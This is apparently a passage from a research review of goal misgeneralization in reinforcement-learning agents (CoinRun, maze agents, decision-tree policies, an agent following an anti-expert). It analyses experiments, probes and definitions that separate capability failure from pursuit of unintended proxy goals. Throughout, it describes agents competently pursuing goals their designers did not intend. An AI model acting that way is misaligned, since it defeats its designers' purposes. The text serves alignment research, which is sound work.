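Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at collecting moved coins in the test, and larger shares helped further. If every level takes up the same amount of training, 2% is about 4 million of the 200 million time steps.

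Shah and colleagues varied how far the coins could lie from the end of the level. They chose each coin's horizontal position at random within a range, in steps of 10% of the level's length. When the range covered only the rightmost 20%, agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including the first four-fifths, where they had never seen one.

These results show that the networks can detect coins and act on what they detect, whereas Shah and colleagues' booking program could not compute the number of daytime flights under any setting of its weights. The results do not show that the agent with default training could detect the coin, because they come from new agents that were trained under different conditions and developed their own features. In default training, running right earned every available reward, so a better coin detector would have brought no advantage. It did bring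 an advantage in the altered training, so the new agents may have developed their coin detectors because of the extra variety.

The quick-tuning test would require training the original agent further. The success with 2% of levels suggests that a few million time steps might be enough, but this evidence is indirect because those levels were mixed in with the others throughout training, while the network was still forming its features. An agent that had already learned to run to the right might need more or less training to change.

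#### ACE

Armstrong and colleagues came closer to this test with their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). ACE learns from rewards in the default levels, then continues to learn without rewards in levels with moved coins.

1. In default levels, ACE collects examples of situations that did and didn't earn a reward. Each example contains the last two images, with a grey bar that indicates the agent's action.
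2. The agent explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. These images carry no information about reward.
3. ACE uses both sets of data to produce two hypotheses about what earns reward. In the experiment, one corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. The agent then acts on these hypotheses. A "prudent" version maximises the average of the two. Alternatively, ACE shows a person one image for each hypothesis, the person picks the one that shows success, and the agent trains for 100,000 more time steps with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

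The algorithm behind the third step is proprietary. Armstrong and colleagues say only that it uses unlabelled data and "diversification", which means training several models that fit the same data in different ways and then choosing among them. They describe one published method that trains a single network with several outputs and penalises the outputs for sharing information about unlabelled examples. The two hypotheses about CoinRun both predict every reward correctly in the default levels, so those levels cannot separate them. Their predictions differ in levels with moved coins, which a method that looks for such differences could use.

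The prudent agent collected the coin in 65.42% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The version that received a person's choice collected it in 71.70%, and went back for it in the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

ACE shows that a system can learn to recognise getting the coin as a possible goal using only the rewards from default levels, provided it also sees some levels where the coin has been moved. The person only had to choose which of the system's two existing hypotheses was right, and did not have to teach it what a coin looks like.

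The last stage of training also lasted only 100,000 time steps, compared with 200 million for the standard agent. If the ACE agent started that stage with a policy like the standard agent's, such a policy can quickly learn to go after coins, and the standard agent might well pass the quick-tuning test. Armstrong and colleagues write that the agent "continued to learn" in the new levels, which suggests that it started this way, but they do not specify the policy's initial weights. The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so it is debatable whether it performed the task "well", as the test requires. The paper also comes from Aligned AI, the company that developed ACE, so it is not an independent evaluation.

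Even a quick success would not show whether the standard agent had a representation of the coin when it ran past it before the extra training. The agent could have already had a coin detector and learned to connect it to its actions, or it could have learned a new detector within 100,000 steps. Shah and colleagues' definition treats the two cases alike.

### Whether the agent intended to get the coin

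*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of what an agent intends and applies it to CoinRun. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have served it equally well, had that other action been certain to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants intending to make them grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

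Their main definition depends on the agent's own beliefs and preferences, which are hard to examine in a neural network. They therefore also give a behavioural version. Let M be the original situation, let M′ be the same situation except that some outcome is guaranteed, and let Γ(M) and Γ(M′) be the policies that the agent adopts in each. If the agent intended the outcome, then

Γ(M′) ≠ Γ(M).

The full definition also covers agents that act for several reasons at once. It fixes a set of outcomes together and requires that fixing any smaller set would not change the agent's policy.

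Ward and colleagues consider what happens when researchers place the coin in front of the agent. The default agent keeps heading for the end of the level, so they conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with coins in varied positions gets the coin instead, so it passes the test.

An agent that cannot see the coin and an agent that sees it but ignores it both fail, and neither acts differently when the coin is in front of it. The second agent has an internal state that depends on whether the coin is present, though this state does not affect its actions, while the first has no such state. Behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish the two agents.

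Their definition in terms of beliefs does allow for it. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who wants to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Similarly, an agent with no representation of the coin cannot intend to collect it. An agent that represents the coin could intend to collect it, but doesn't if the coin makes no difference to what the agent is trying to achieve.

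The behavioural test can also give the wrong result if the agent doesn't know that the outcome is guaranteed. Suppose an agent wants the coin but cannot see it, and runs right because coins have always been there. Placing a coin within easy reach would not change its behaviour, so the agent would fail the test even though it runs only to get the coin. Ward and colleagues' method assumes that the observers and the agent share the same causal model of the environment, which is not true here. The test is therefore least reliable when the agent may be unable to see its target.

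The coin's position matters too. In Langosco and colleagues' version of the game, touching the coin ends the level. If the coin lies on the agent's route, an agent whose only goal is to move right will collect it, as a coin-seeking agent would. Placing the coin on a ledge above the route or behind the agent would make the test clearer.

### How to look for the coin inside the network

The default agent's behaviour makes it unlikely that the agent was pursuing the coin, but does not show whether it detected the coin. It seems plausible that the agent had a coin detector, because a similar network developed one under similar training. If so, the detector may have depended on the coin's usual surroundings, and it evidently had little influence on the agent's route.

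A probe could test this more directly. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers use linear probes to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A linear probe takes a list of activations g from the network and calculates a score for each possible answer k:

l_k = w_k · g

Training adjusts the weights w_k so that the correct answer gets the highest score. Such a probe could predict, for example, how many targets are still empty in Sokoban or whether a given part of a CoinRun image contains a coin.

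In default levels, a probe could predict the coin's presence just from the wall beside it, so researchers would need images of coins away from walls and of end walls without coins. They would also need to run the same probe on an untrained network. Even random filters can pass on information about colour, so a probe might find a yellow coin in a network that had learned nothing about coins.

If the probe found the coin only in the trained network, researchers could remove the relevant activity, as in the buzzsaw experiment, and let the agent play levels with moved coins. If the agent's route changed, that would indicate that its policy had made some use of the coin. If the route stayed the same, the agent would look more like the unused-detector agent, although the network might have a second way of detecting coins that the edit had missed.

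Attribution maps alone would be less informative. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) uses such maps to compare five agents trained on procedurally generated environments. One of its measures, attention diversity, describes how widely an agent's focus spreads across the image. An agent could score highly whether or not it focused on the coin.

Even an attribution map that highlighted the coin would not show that the agent was pursuing it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) notes that attribution methods often suggest that agents attend to the relevant parts of the screen, but do not capture the reasoning behind their actions. The paper also tests object-centric agents, which work with a description of the scene as separate objects, and finds that they too failed to adapt when their environments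 were simplified. A CoinRun agent that received the coin's exact position might therefore still learn to run right.

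## The yellow line that was often invisible

In CoinRun, the coin was on the agent's screen, and the doubt is about what the network did with it. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in a maze, where the doubt starts with the input, because the target was often missing from the image the network received.

During training, a yellow diagonal line lay at a random place in each maze, and the agent was rewarded for reaching it. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, so the agent could match either the colour of its old target or its shape. Because the line's location varied, position could not serve as a proxy goal. It could in CoinRun and in a companion maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner during training. The researchers call this "observation ambiguity" because several features of the image identify the target in training but belong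 to different objects in the test.

The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs in which it had to cross the red line to get there. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent generalised by colour rather than shape, and that this is goal misgeneralization if the designers meant it to collect lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek set out to reproduce the experiment with the same code and noticed that the agent often could not see both the line and the gem, although the original description suggests a choice between two visible objects. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent, so each pixel replaces 64. The mazes have up to 25 squares on a side, and in the largest ones a square is only two or three pixels wide after shrinking. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the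 line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. An object that survived in a large maze consisted of one to four coloured pixels, enough to show its colour but hardly its shape.

The original drawings had two smaller flaws. The yellow line and the gem were slightly different shades, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. If anything, both flaws should have made the gem less attractive to an agent looking for the yellow line's shade.

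### What the 89% can rule out

A rough calculation, which comes from neither paper, illustrates how much the missing objects matter. Suppose the line is visible in 50% of levels and the gem in 80%, independently. An agent that detects only one object goes to it, and an agent that detects neither is equally likely to reach either one first. The table gives the probability that each of three imaginary agents takes the gem.

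| What the image shows | Share of levels | Agent that likes both equally | Agent that sees both and prefers gems | Agent that never detects red lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line and gem | 40% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gem only | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Line only | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All levels | 100% | 65% | 85% | 90% |

The indifferent agent takes the gem in 65% of levels only because the gem is visible more often. Even an agent that preferred lines, as its designers may have intended, would take the gem in 45% of them.

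With 102 runs, the observed 89% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so it is much too high for an indifferent agent but consistent with both 85% and 90%. An agent that prefers gems and an agent blind to red lines behave the same way whenever the gem is visible. They differ only in the tenth of levels that show the line alone, where the agent that prefers gems walks to the line and the blind agent reaches the line first only half the time. Over 102 runs, the difference is about five runs.

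The counting method doesn't help separate them. Langosco and colleagues left out runs in which the line blocked the way to the gem, but don't mention leaving out runs in which the gem blocked the way to the line. If the gem intercepted a quarter of the runs toward the line, the three predictions would rise to about 74%, 89% and 92.5%.

A maze containing only a red line would be a better test. An agent that detects red lines but prefers gems should walk straight to the line, while one that cannot detect red lines should wander.

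The shrinking presumably erased the yellow line about as often in training. When the line was invisible, the agent still earned its reward if it happened to reach it within 500 steps. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, in addition to walking to a yellow line it could see. Such a routine would often bring the agent to its target even if it had no representation of where the target was. The erased-coin agent could not have succeeded this way, because it had no time to search.

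### The same choice with both objects in view

To give agents a fair choice, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler 5-by-5 maze in which both shapes stay visible after the shrinking. They redrew the objects in pure colours and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the only way to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

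They measured an agent's preference by how often it reached one object before the other in 1,000 test levels, and its competence by how many steps it took to reach either one. A trained agent takes about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random. When the maze held a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent accidentally stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of runs. An agent that reaches one object first in 80% of runs therefore already counts as fully preferring it.

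The first 100 agents trained on a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and training levels. Most stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although a few had no preference. Vanishing lines therefore cannot be the only reason for the original result.

When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. A designer who had trained only one agent could have concluded that such agents follow shape or that they follow colour, depending on the seed.

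Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to which color channel, red or green, each agent had learned to use to find yellow. An agent that relies on the red channel gets no bright signal from a green line and goes for the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel gets a signal from both objects, and in that channel the green line looks like the line from its training.

This explanation seems to need shape as well as colour. The yellow gem is as bright in the green channel as the green line, so an agent that responded only to that brightness would not prefer the line. The agents that did prefer it were probably sensitive to its shape, or at least to its pattern of pixels. If offered a red line and a yellow gem, the same agents might well have chosen the gem and appeared insensitive to shape.

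The mazes in these tests had textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. This might be why green lines attracted many more agents than red ones. To check, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between the two lines, about as many preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

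The researchers then tested whether reliance on the green channel could explain why agents chose the gem. An agent that uses only this channel cannot see a red line on a black background. It should therefore choose a green line over a red one, and also a yellow gem over a red line. They fitted a linear regression to predict each agent's preference for the gem over the red line from its preference for the green line over the red line. The regression accounts for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

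Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the relationship "reasonably strong" but had expected a closer one. Both preferences involve the red line, so anything that made an agent neglect red lines would make the two correlate. An agent that detected red lines but disliked them would fit the regression as well as one that could not detect them.

### One blind spot and two kinds of failure

Some of the agents trained on textured backgrounds lost competence when the choice was between a blue line and a yellow gem. Failing to recognise the line as a target doesn't alone explain this. An agent that looks for something bright in the red and green channels would miss a blue line, which has no red or green in it, but it should still have gone to the yellow gem, which is bright in both.

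The blue line must have disturbed some agents in another way. An agent might, for example, take it for a wall and plan its route around it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that agents trained on a red line may take blue and green lines for walls, though they describe the loss of competence only as a clue to the role of the channels.

The effect of a blind spot alone is easier to see when a maze contains nothing the agent can detect. The researchers trained 512 more agents to reach a white line, which is bright in all three channels, on a black background. One of these agents strongly favoured purple lines, which combine red and blue. But when both lines in the maze used a single channel, such as one red and one green, it did worse than an agent that moves at random. Perhaps it needed a signal in more than one channel to recognise a target. An agent can do worse than random by repeating a move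 that leads nowhere, whereas random moves eventually lead out of a corner.

The same gap in perception can therefore produce two kinds of failure. An agent might detect yellow lines through the green channel alone, against a black background, when its designers want it to collect lines of any colour. In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it walks to the gem in about four steps, which looks like goal misgeneralization. If the designers replace the gem with a second red line, the same network sees nothing to walk to, so the agent wanders or gets stuck, which looks like a capability failure.

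Definitions that depend only on whether the agent competently pursues some other goal would classify the two runs differently. Shah and colleagues' capability condition depends instead on whether a little further training would enable the agent to collect red lines, and the answer is presumably much the same in both mazes. If the agent could not learn this quickly, both runs would be capability failures, including the one that ends at the gem.

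### Results that the colour channels do not explain

An experiment by Ramanauskas and Şimşek contradicted the single-channel explanation. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Such a line appears only in the red channel, so the agents had to detect it there, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the gem, even though the yellow line looks exactly like the training line in the red channel. The researchers write that they cannot explain the result.

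Some agents may have avoided the yellow line because of the green in it. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, they took the red line in more than 80% of levels, so they stepped on the other line less often than one would expect by accident. This suggests that they steered around it. If they did, they must have detected the green and blue lines and so had a representation of them, although no such line had appeared in their training.

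One agent trained on a red line also pursued blue lines. It competently chose them over green lines and slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem. A pure red line contains no blue, so it is unclear how training on red could have led to this.

Some agents trained on a yellow line did surprisingly well when both objects were invisible. They needed 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for random movement. The researchers do not know how they did it. A fixed route through the maze could explain this, since the maze has only 25 squares and no dead ends. An agent following such a route would be fairly competent at reaching targets it could not detect.

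The researchers also tried grey backgrounds, which make a line of any pure colour visible in all three channels. As they expected, the difference between red and green lines disappeared. But many more agents lost competence, even though they could see the lines in every channel.

Since nobody looked inside the networks, the agents' blind spots remain inferences.

### Larger objects and a preference for shape

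Brown and Young gave their agents more detailed images. Each maze is 8 by 8 squares, and each square is 16 by 16 pixels, so the whole image is 128 by 128 pixels. A goal object is red, blue or black, and its shape is a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring.

The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals. They then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal that was either red or black, which produced another 96 agents. Each stage lasted three million steps. These 108 agents trained in mazes without distractors, which are objects that earn no reward. Further agents trained with distractors brought the total to 298.

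After training, each agent faced every possible pair of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. Some of the objects were green or had one of two new shapes, which none of the goals had. To find out whether an agent's choices were coherent, the researchers gave each object a score V and assumed that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

This is the Elo formula, which chess organisations use to rate players. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, the formula implies that it also prefers A to C. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's choices in the rest. On average, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of cases. This average covers almost all of the 298 agents, including those trained with distractors, and leaves out pairs in which the two objects did almost equally well.

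The agents' choices among unfamiliar objects were therefore far from random. But an agent can rank objects coherently without detecting all of them. An object it cannot see would consistently get a low score, and so would one it sees and ignores.

#### Which features win

Shape generally outweighed colour among the agents trained on a single goal. Crosses had the strongest influence on later choices and black had the weakest. The maze walls are also black, so a black goal's colour does little to set it apart. There were exceptions to the general pattern, such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. An agent trained on a red cross, by contrast, strongly preferred crosses to red objects.

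Brown and Young fitted a model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training. In this model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Each feature has a strength, which determines how readily agents come to value it when it belongs to their goal. The fitted strengths are 8.88 for crosses, 6.14 for rings, 6.12 for pluses, 4.84 for blue, 4.52 for red, 3.50 for diamonds and 1.59 for black. The model also has an interaction for each pair of features, because training on one feature can raise or lower the value agents place on another.

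If all values start at zero, training on a goal gives each of its two features a value proportional to the feature's own strength plus the interaction between them. The interaction is −0.41 for red and cross, and 0.35 for red and diamond. The fitted numbers then imply the following split:

| Goal | Colour | Shape | Shape's share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4.52 − 0.41 = 4.11 | 8.88 − 0.41 = 8.47 | 67% |
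| Red diamond | 4.52 + 0.35 = 4.87 | 3.50 + 0.35 = 3.85 | 44% |

The model therefore reproduces the reversal between the two agents. Whether shape or colour has the stronger influence depends on the specific shape and colour. Research on image classifiers also finds that networks tend to rely on easily extracted features.

#### Goals that outlast their training

Agents often kept values from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, though it had also come to value crosses. Across the two-stage agents, features that belonged only to the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents whose first goal lacked them.

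In the second stage, this agent trained for three million steps in mazes with no blue objects or diamonds, but its network still responded to both afterwards. A network can therefore keep a detector that its training no longer requires. Whether an agent can detect its target may depend on its entire training history, including stages with other goals.

Results from the two-stage agents also suggest that an agent that can already navigate a maze can learn to pursue a new object fairly quickly. In Brown and Young's examples, an agent's reward often fell when its goal changed and then recovered rapidly. For some goals it didn't fall at all, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued. If the agents trained on yellow lines learn this quickly too, they would pass the quick-tuning test for red lines even if they initially had no red-line detector. Their choice of the gem would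 then be goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition.

#### What becomes of the colour result

Langosco and colleagues present their agent's choice of the gem as generalisation by colour. The later experiments make it doubtful that such agents favour colour in general. In the original images, the line was often missing and the remaining objects were sometimes only a few pixels in size, so the agent had little shape to learn. Where the objects were larger, shape usually had more influence.

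But size cannot be the whole explanation. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line in the 5 by 5 maze, where a square is about 13 pixels wide, nearly as wide as the squares in Brown and Young's mazes. The colours and backgrounds may matter too. On a black background, a red line is visible only in the red channel. The floor in Brown and Young's mazes cannot be black, because the walls are. If the floor is light, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel, so an agent that learned to find one could find the other in the same way.

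The networks also differed, and Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Nobody has varied the size of the objects, the background and the network separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. But a designer might be able to turn an agent that follows colour into one that follows shape by redrawing the maze, without changing the reward.

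## Agents that had the target available and did not pursue it

In the companion to the line-and-gem maze, a mouse searches for cheese, and researchers who examined its network found internal states that track the cheese. Two other cases also show more than usual about what an agent had access to: a policy whose rules a person can read, and an agent that received its own penalties as input.

### Cheese in the corner

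Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because heading for the corner no longer led straight to the cheese.

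In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in detail. It had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares.

These mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start the same and split at what the researchers call the decision square. They sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with cheese in the 5 by 5 region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It therefore chose the corner over the cheese in at most 28.6% of them, and probably fewer, because in some mazes it reached neither.

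A regression using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The agent was less likely to get cheese that was far from the corner or many steps from the decision square. The straight-line distance from the decision square also seemed to matter, even after accounting for the number of steps. If the agent's only goal were to reach the cheese quickly, straight-line distance would not matter, so Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

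#### Channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, positive activations appear where the cheese's position in the maze maps onto the grid, and they move when the cheese moves.

To test whether the policy uses these channels, the researchers ran the network on each of 200 mazes and replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. The swap changed the network's preferred action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choices largely through the cheese's position, but they also seem to carry some other information about the maze.

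A broader measure gave a weaker result. Across all the open squares of 30 mazes, swapping in activity from mazes with randomly placed cheese changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Mini and colleagues say this is somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. However, in most corridors the next step is the same whether the agent is heading for the cheese or the corner, so an average over all squares may obscure large changes at the few where the routes differ.

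The researchers could also redirect the agent by editing a single activation out of the layer's 32,768. When they set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they calculated

P = (π(a₀ | s₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · … · π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁))^(1/t),

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the squares along the direct route to the chosen square, t is the number of steps, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes the correct step a from square s. P is thus a typical probability per step. If the agent takes every step correctly with probability 0.9, P is 0.9 however long the route is.

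In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average P of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked even better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route from the agent's starting point to the top right corner.

The researchers could also make the agent behave as if there were no cheese. They recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted the difference while the agent played. In 100 mazes, this substantially reduced the probability that the agent turned toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding the difference instead did not affect that probability.

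#### Represented, used, and sometimes outweighed

These experiments provide good evidence that the network represents the cheese and that its policy uses the representation. When the agent passes the cheese on its way to the corner, the corner seems to influence the policy more than the cheese does. This behavior comes closest to that of an agent whose policy does not use its detector, but "unused" is too strong because the same detector guides the agent in many other mazes.

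In the swapping experiment, when the copied activity came from a maze with cheese near the corner, the agent went to that location in its own maze. It ignored the location when the cheese was far from the corner.

The detector may respond more weakly to distant cheese, in which case some failures would be partly failures of perception. The main results combine mazes where the agent took the cheese with mazes where it did not, so they don't rule this out. But if a weak signal were the problem, strengthening it by adding the cheese difference to the layer should have helped, and it did not.

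Alternatively, the agent may be bad at reaching places away from the corner, since every route in its training ended there. This may explain some failures, but in most mazes the agent reaches cheese outside the training region without extra training. That is strong evidence that it meets Shah and colleagues' capability condition and that its trips to the corner are goal misgeneralization by their definition.

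The same conclusion does not follow for the agent that trained with the cheese fixed in the corner. Mini and colleagues mention that the networks trained on regions of size 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares. An agent can earn every reward without detecting the cheese if it is always in the same square, but a detector saves the agent from searching when the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region. The agent that ignores the cheese in the best-known version of the experiment may therefore have no cheese detector, while the agent with a known detector usually gets the cheese.

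### A policy with readable rules

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. If a policy takes this form, researchers can read the tests to find out whether it ever checks for its target. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents SYMPOL, a method that trains such trees directly by reinforcement learning. A more common method is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour, but the tree may act differently from the network. SYMPOL avoids this mismatch because the tree it trains is the policy that acts.

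Marton uses SYMPOL to study goal misgeneralization in DistShift, a small grid world. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) also includes this case. The agent has to reach a goal square while avoiding lava. During training, the goal square was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent sees only a 3 by 3 section of the grid, and each test in its decision tree checks whether a particular object is in a particular cell of that section.

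The tree solved the training level consistently. According to Marton, it had essentially learned two rules:

1. Keep an empty square on the left, which in this level amounts to following the wall.
2. Do not step into lava.

Neither rule mentions the goal square. The agent reached it because the wall led there.

If this summary is complete, the tree has no representation of its target. Its test for an empty square gives a different result when the goal square is there, but it gives that same result for a wall, so it does not track the goal square. The architecture can support a goal detector, because when Marton retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, the new tree identified the goal square and walked into it. The original tree lacks a detector because its training never produced one. For much of a run, the goal square is also outside the tree's small field of view and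 so absent from its input.

#### Stuck, or following the wrong goal?

Marton tested the original tree in levels where both the goal square and the lava had moved, and the agent got stuck. He calls this goal misgeneralization, which he describes as learning robust skills but following unintended goals. However, getting stuck is usually a sign of capability failure. Langosco and colleagues count a CoinRun agent that dies or gets stuck as a capability failure, and Shah and colleagues illustrate capability failure with the flipped-view agent, which also got stuck.

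Shah and colleagues also want their examples to show near-optimal performance on some non-trivial task. The stuck agent still avoids lava, but an agent that never moved would also avoid it. The stuck agent might be following its wall rule correctly, but the rule no longer takes it anywhere.

The tree was unlikely to learn robust skills because its training level, DistShift, has a single layout. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough to produce robust skills, and that agents otherwise tend to memorise simple sequences of actions. The tree learned rules that were just sufficient for the one layout.

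Moving only the goal square would be a better test of Marton's label. The tree does not check for the goal square, so the agent should still follow the wall to the top right corner, at least if the goal square is not on its route. It would then have competently reached its target's old location, as the mouse does. Marton writes that the agent gets stuck when the goal or lava positions change, but an agent waiting in the empty corner would also look stuck. If the lava moves and blocks its way, the agent fails to reach even the old location.

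The capability condition also counts against the label. Suppose someone added a test to the tree that made the agent step onto the goal square whenever it was next to it. The tree would then have the detector it lacked, but an agent stuck elsewhere in the level would never get close enough to use it. The agent would also have to learn to search and to get around lava, which is most of the task. The retrained tree learned to do this, so the architecture is capable of it, but that doesn't show that a little tuning would have been enough for the original tree. For the levels Marton tested, "capability failure" seems the better description.

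### A guide that is always wrong

The agent that follows a partner from sphere to sphere comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Its developers wanted it to learn the correct order by watching an expert and to remember that order after the expert left, so during training the expert sometimes disappeared partway through an episode. The agent has a memory and receives its past reward as an input. It was also trained to predict its partner's position.

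Shah and colleagues tested this agent with three kinds of partner in worlds with five spheres, running each pairing with 100 random seeds:

- With an expert, the agent did about as well as the expert.
- With an "anti-expert", which always goes to an incorrect next sphere, the agent kept following. It scored far worse than a random policy, which usually scores 0 or 1.
- The third partner moved at random.

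They do not list a test in which the agent had no partner.

Shah and colleagues classify the agent's behaviour with the anti-expert as goal misgeneralization. The agent navigates obstacles with great skill, but it follows its partner instead of visiting the spheres in the right order. It does so even though its input includes the penalties, and the researchers write that it is "straightforward in principle" for the agent to realise that it is visiting the wrong places.

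#### What the penalties reveal

In the game described in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), a player gains 1 point for the first sphere it enters and for each correct next sphere. A player that enters an incorrect sphere loses 1 point and continues as if that sphere were the first. The correct order is a loop, which players may follow in either direction. An agent that follows an anti-expert exactly therefore gains 1 point at the first sphere and loses 1 at every sphere after that, which gives it a score of −8 after ten spheres.

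An ideal reasoner could use these penalties to work out the whole order from a single tour by the anti-expert, without exploring on its own. With five spheres in a loop, each sphere has two neighbours, which are correct next choices, and two non-neighbours, which are incorrect. Suppose the correct loop is 1–2–3–4–5, and the anti-expert visits the spheres in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The agent receives four penalties, which show that 1 and 3 are not neighbours, and neither are 3 and 5, 5 and 2, or 2 and 4. Since every sphere has exactly two non-neighbours, 1 and 4 must be the remaining pair of non-neighbours. The other five pairs form the correct loop.

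The agent's input therefore contains a usable trace of the correct order. The capability condition, however, concerns what the agent could do with that input. Shah and colleagues list the agent's capabilities in this example as traversing the environment and imitating another agent. They do not list working out the order from rewards, although the agent would need to do this, or something equivalent, to succeed without a reliable guide.

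#### Whether the agent could manage alone

Bhoopchand and colleagues' measure of how much an agent learns from an expert provides indirect evidence. They define cultural transmission as

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E,

where E is the expert's score, and A_full, A_half and A_solo are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, for the first half, or not at all. The table shows the result for three idealised agents.

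| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the expert but remembers nothing | E | E/2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows the expert and remembers the order | E | E | 0 | 1 |
| Finds the order without help | E | E | E | 0 |

A high CT therefore implies a low score when the agent is alone. If an agent never outscores the expert, its solo score is at most (1 − CT) · E, where E is the expert's score, so an agent with a CT of 0.75 earns at most a quarter of the expert's score.

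Shah and colleagues tested an agent trained with automatic domain randomisation, which gradually adds new kinds of tasks while, according to Bhoopchand and colleagues, maintaining a high level of cultural transmission. The procedure thus favours tasks on which the agent does poorly alone but benefits greatly from an expert. This suggests that the agent could not reliably find the order by itself in worlds like those it trained in, though it may have been able to in easier ones.

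A simpler version of the agent, trained without the randomisation procedure in a small empty world with four spheres, did learn to solve the task without the expert. It first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the order after the expert left. Later in training, its CT fell back toward 0 while its score kept rising. By then it was trying different orders, inferring the correct one from the results, and completing the loop more efficiently than the expert.

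An agent with this architecture can therefore learn to infer the order from rewards, but the task was much easier than Shah and colleagues' task. At the start of an episode, a player has a 2/(n − 1)! chance of guessing a correct order for n spheres, which is one in three for four spheres and one in twelve for five. Shah and colleagues' worlds were also larger and contained obstacles.

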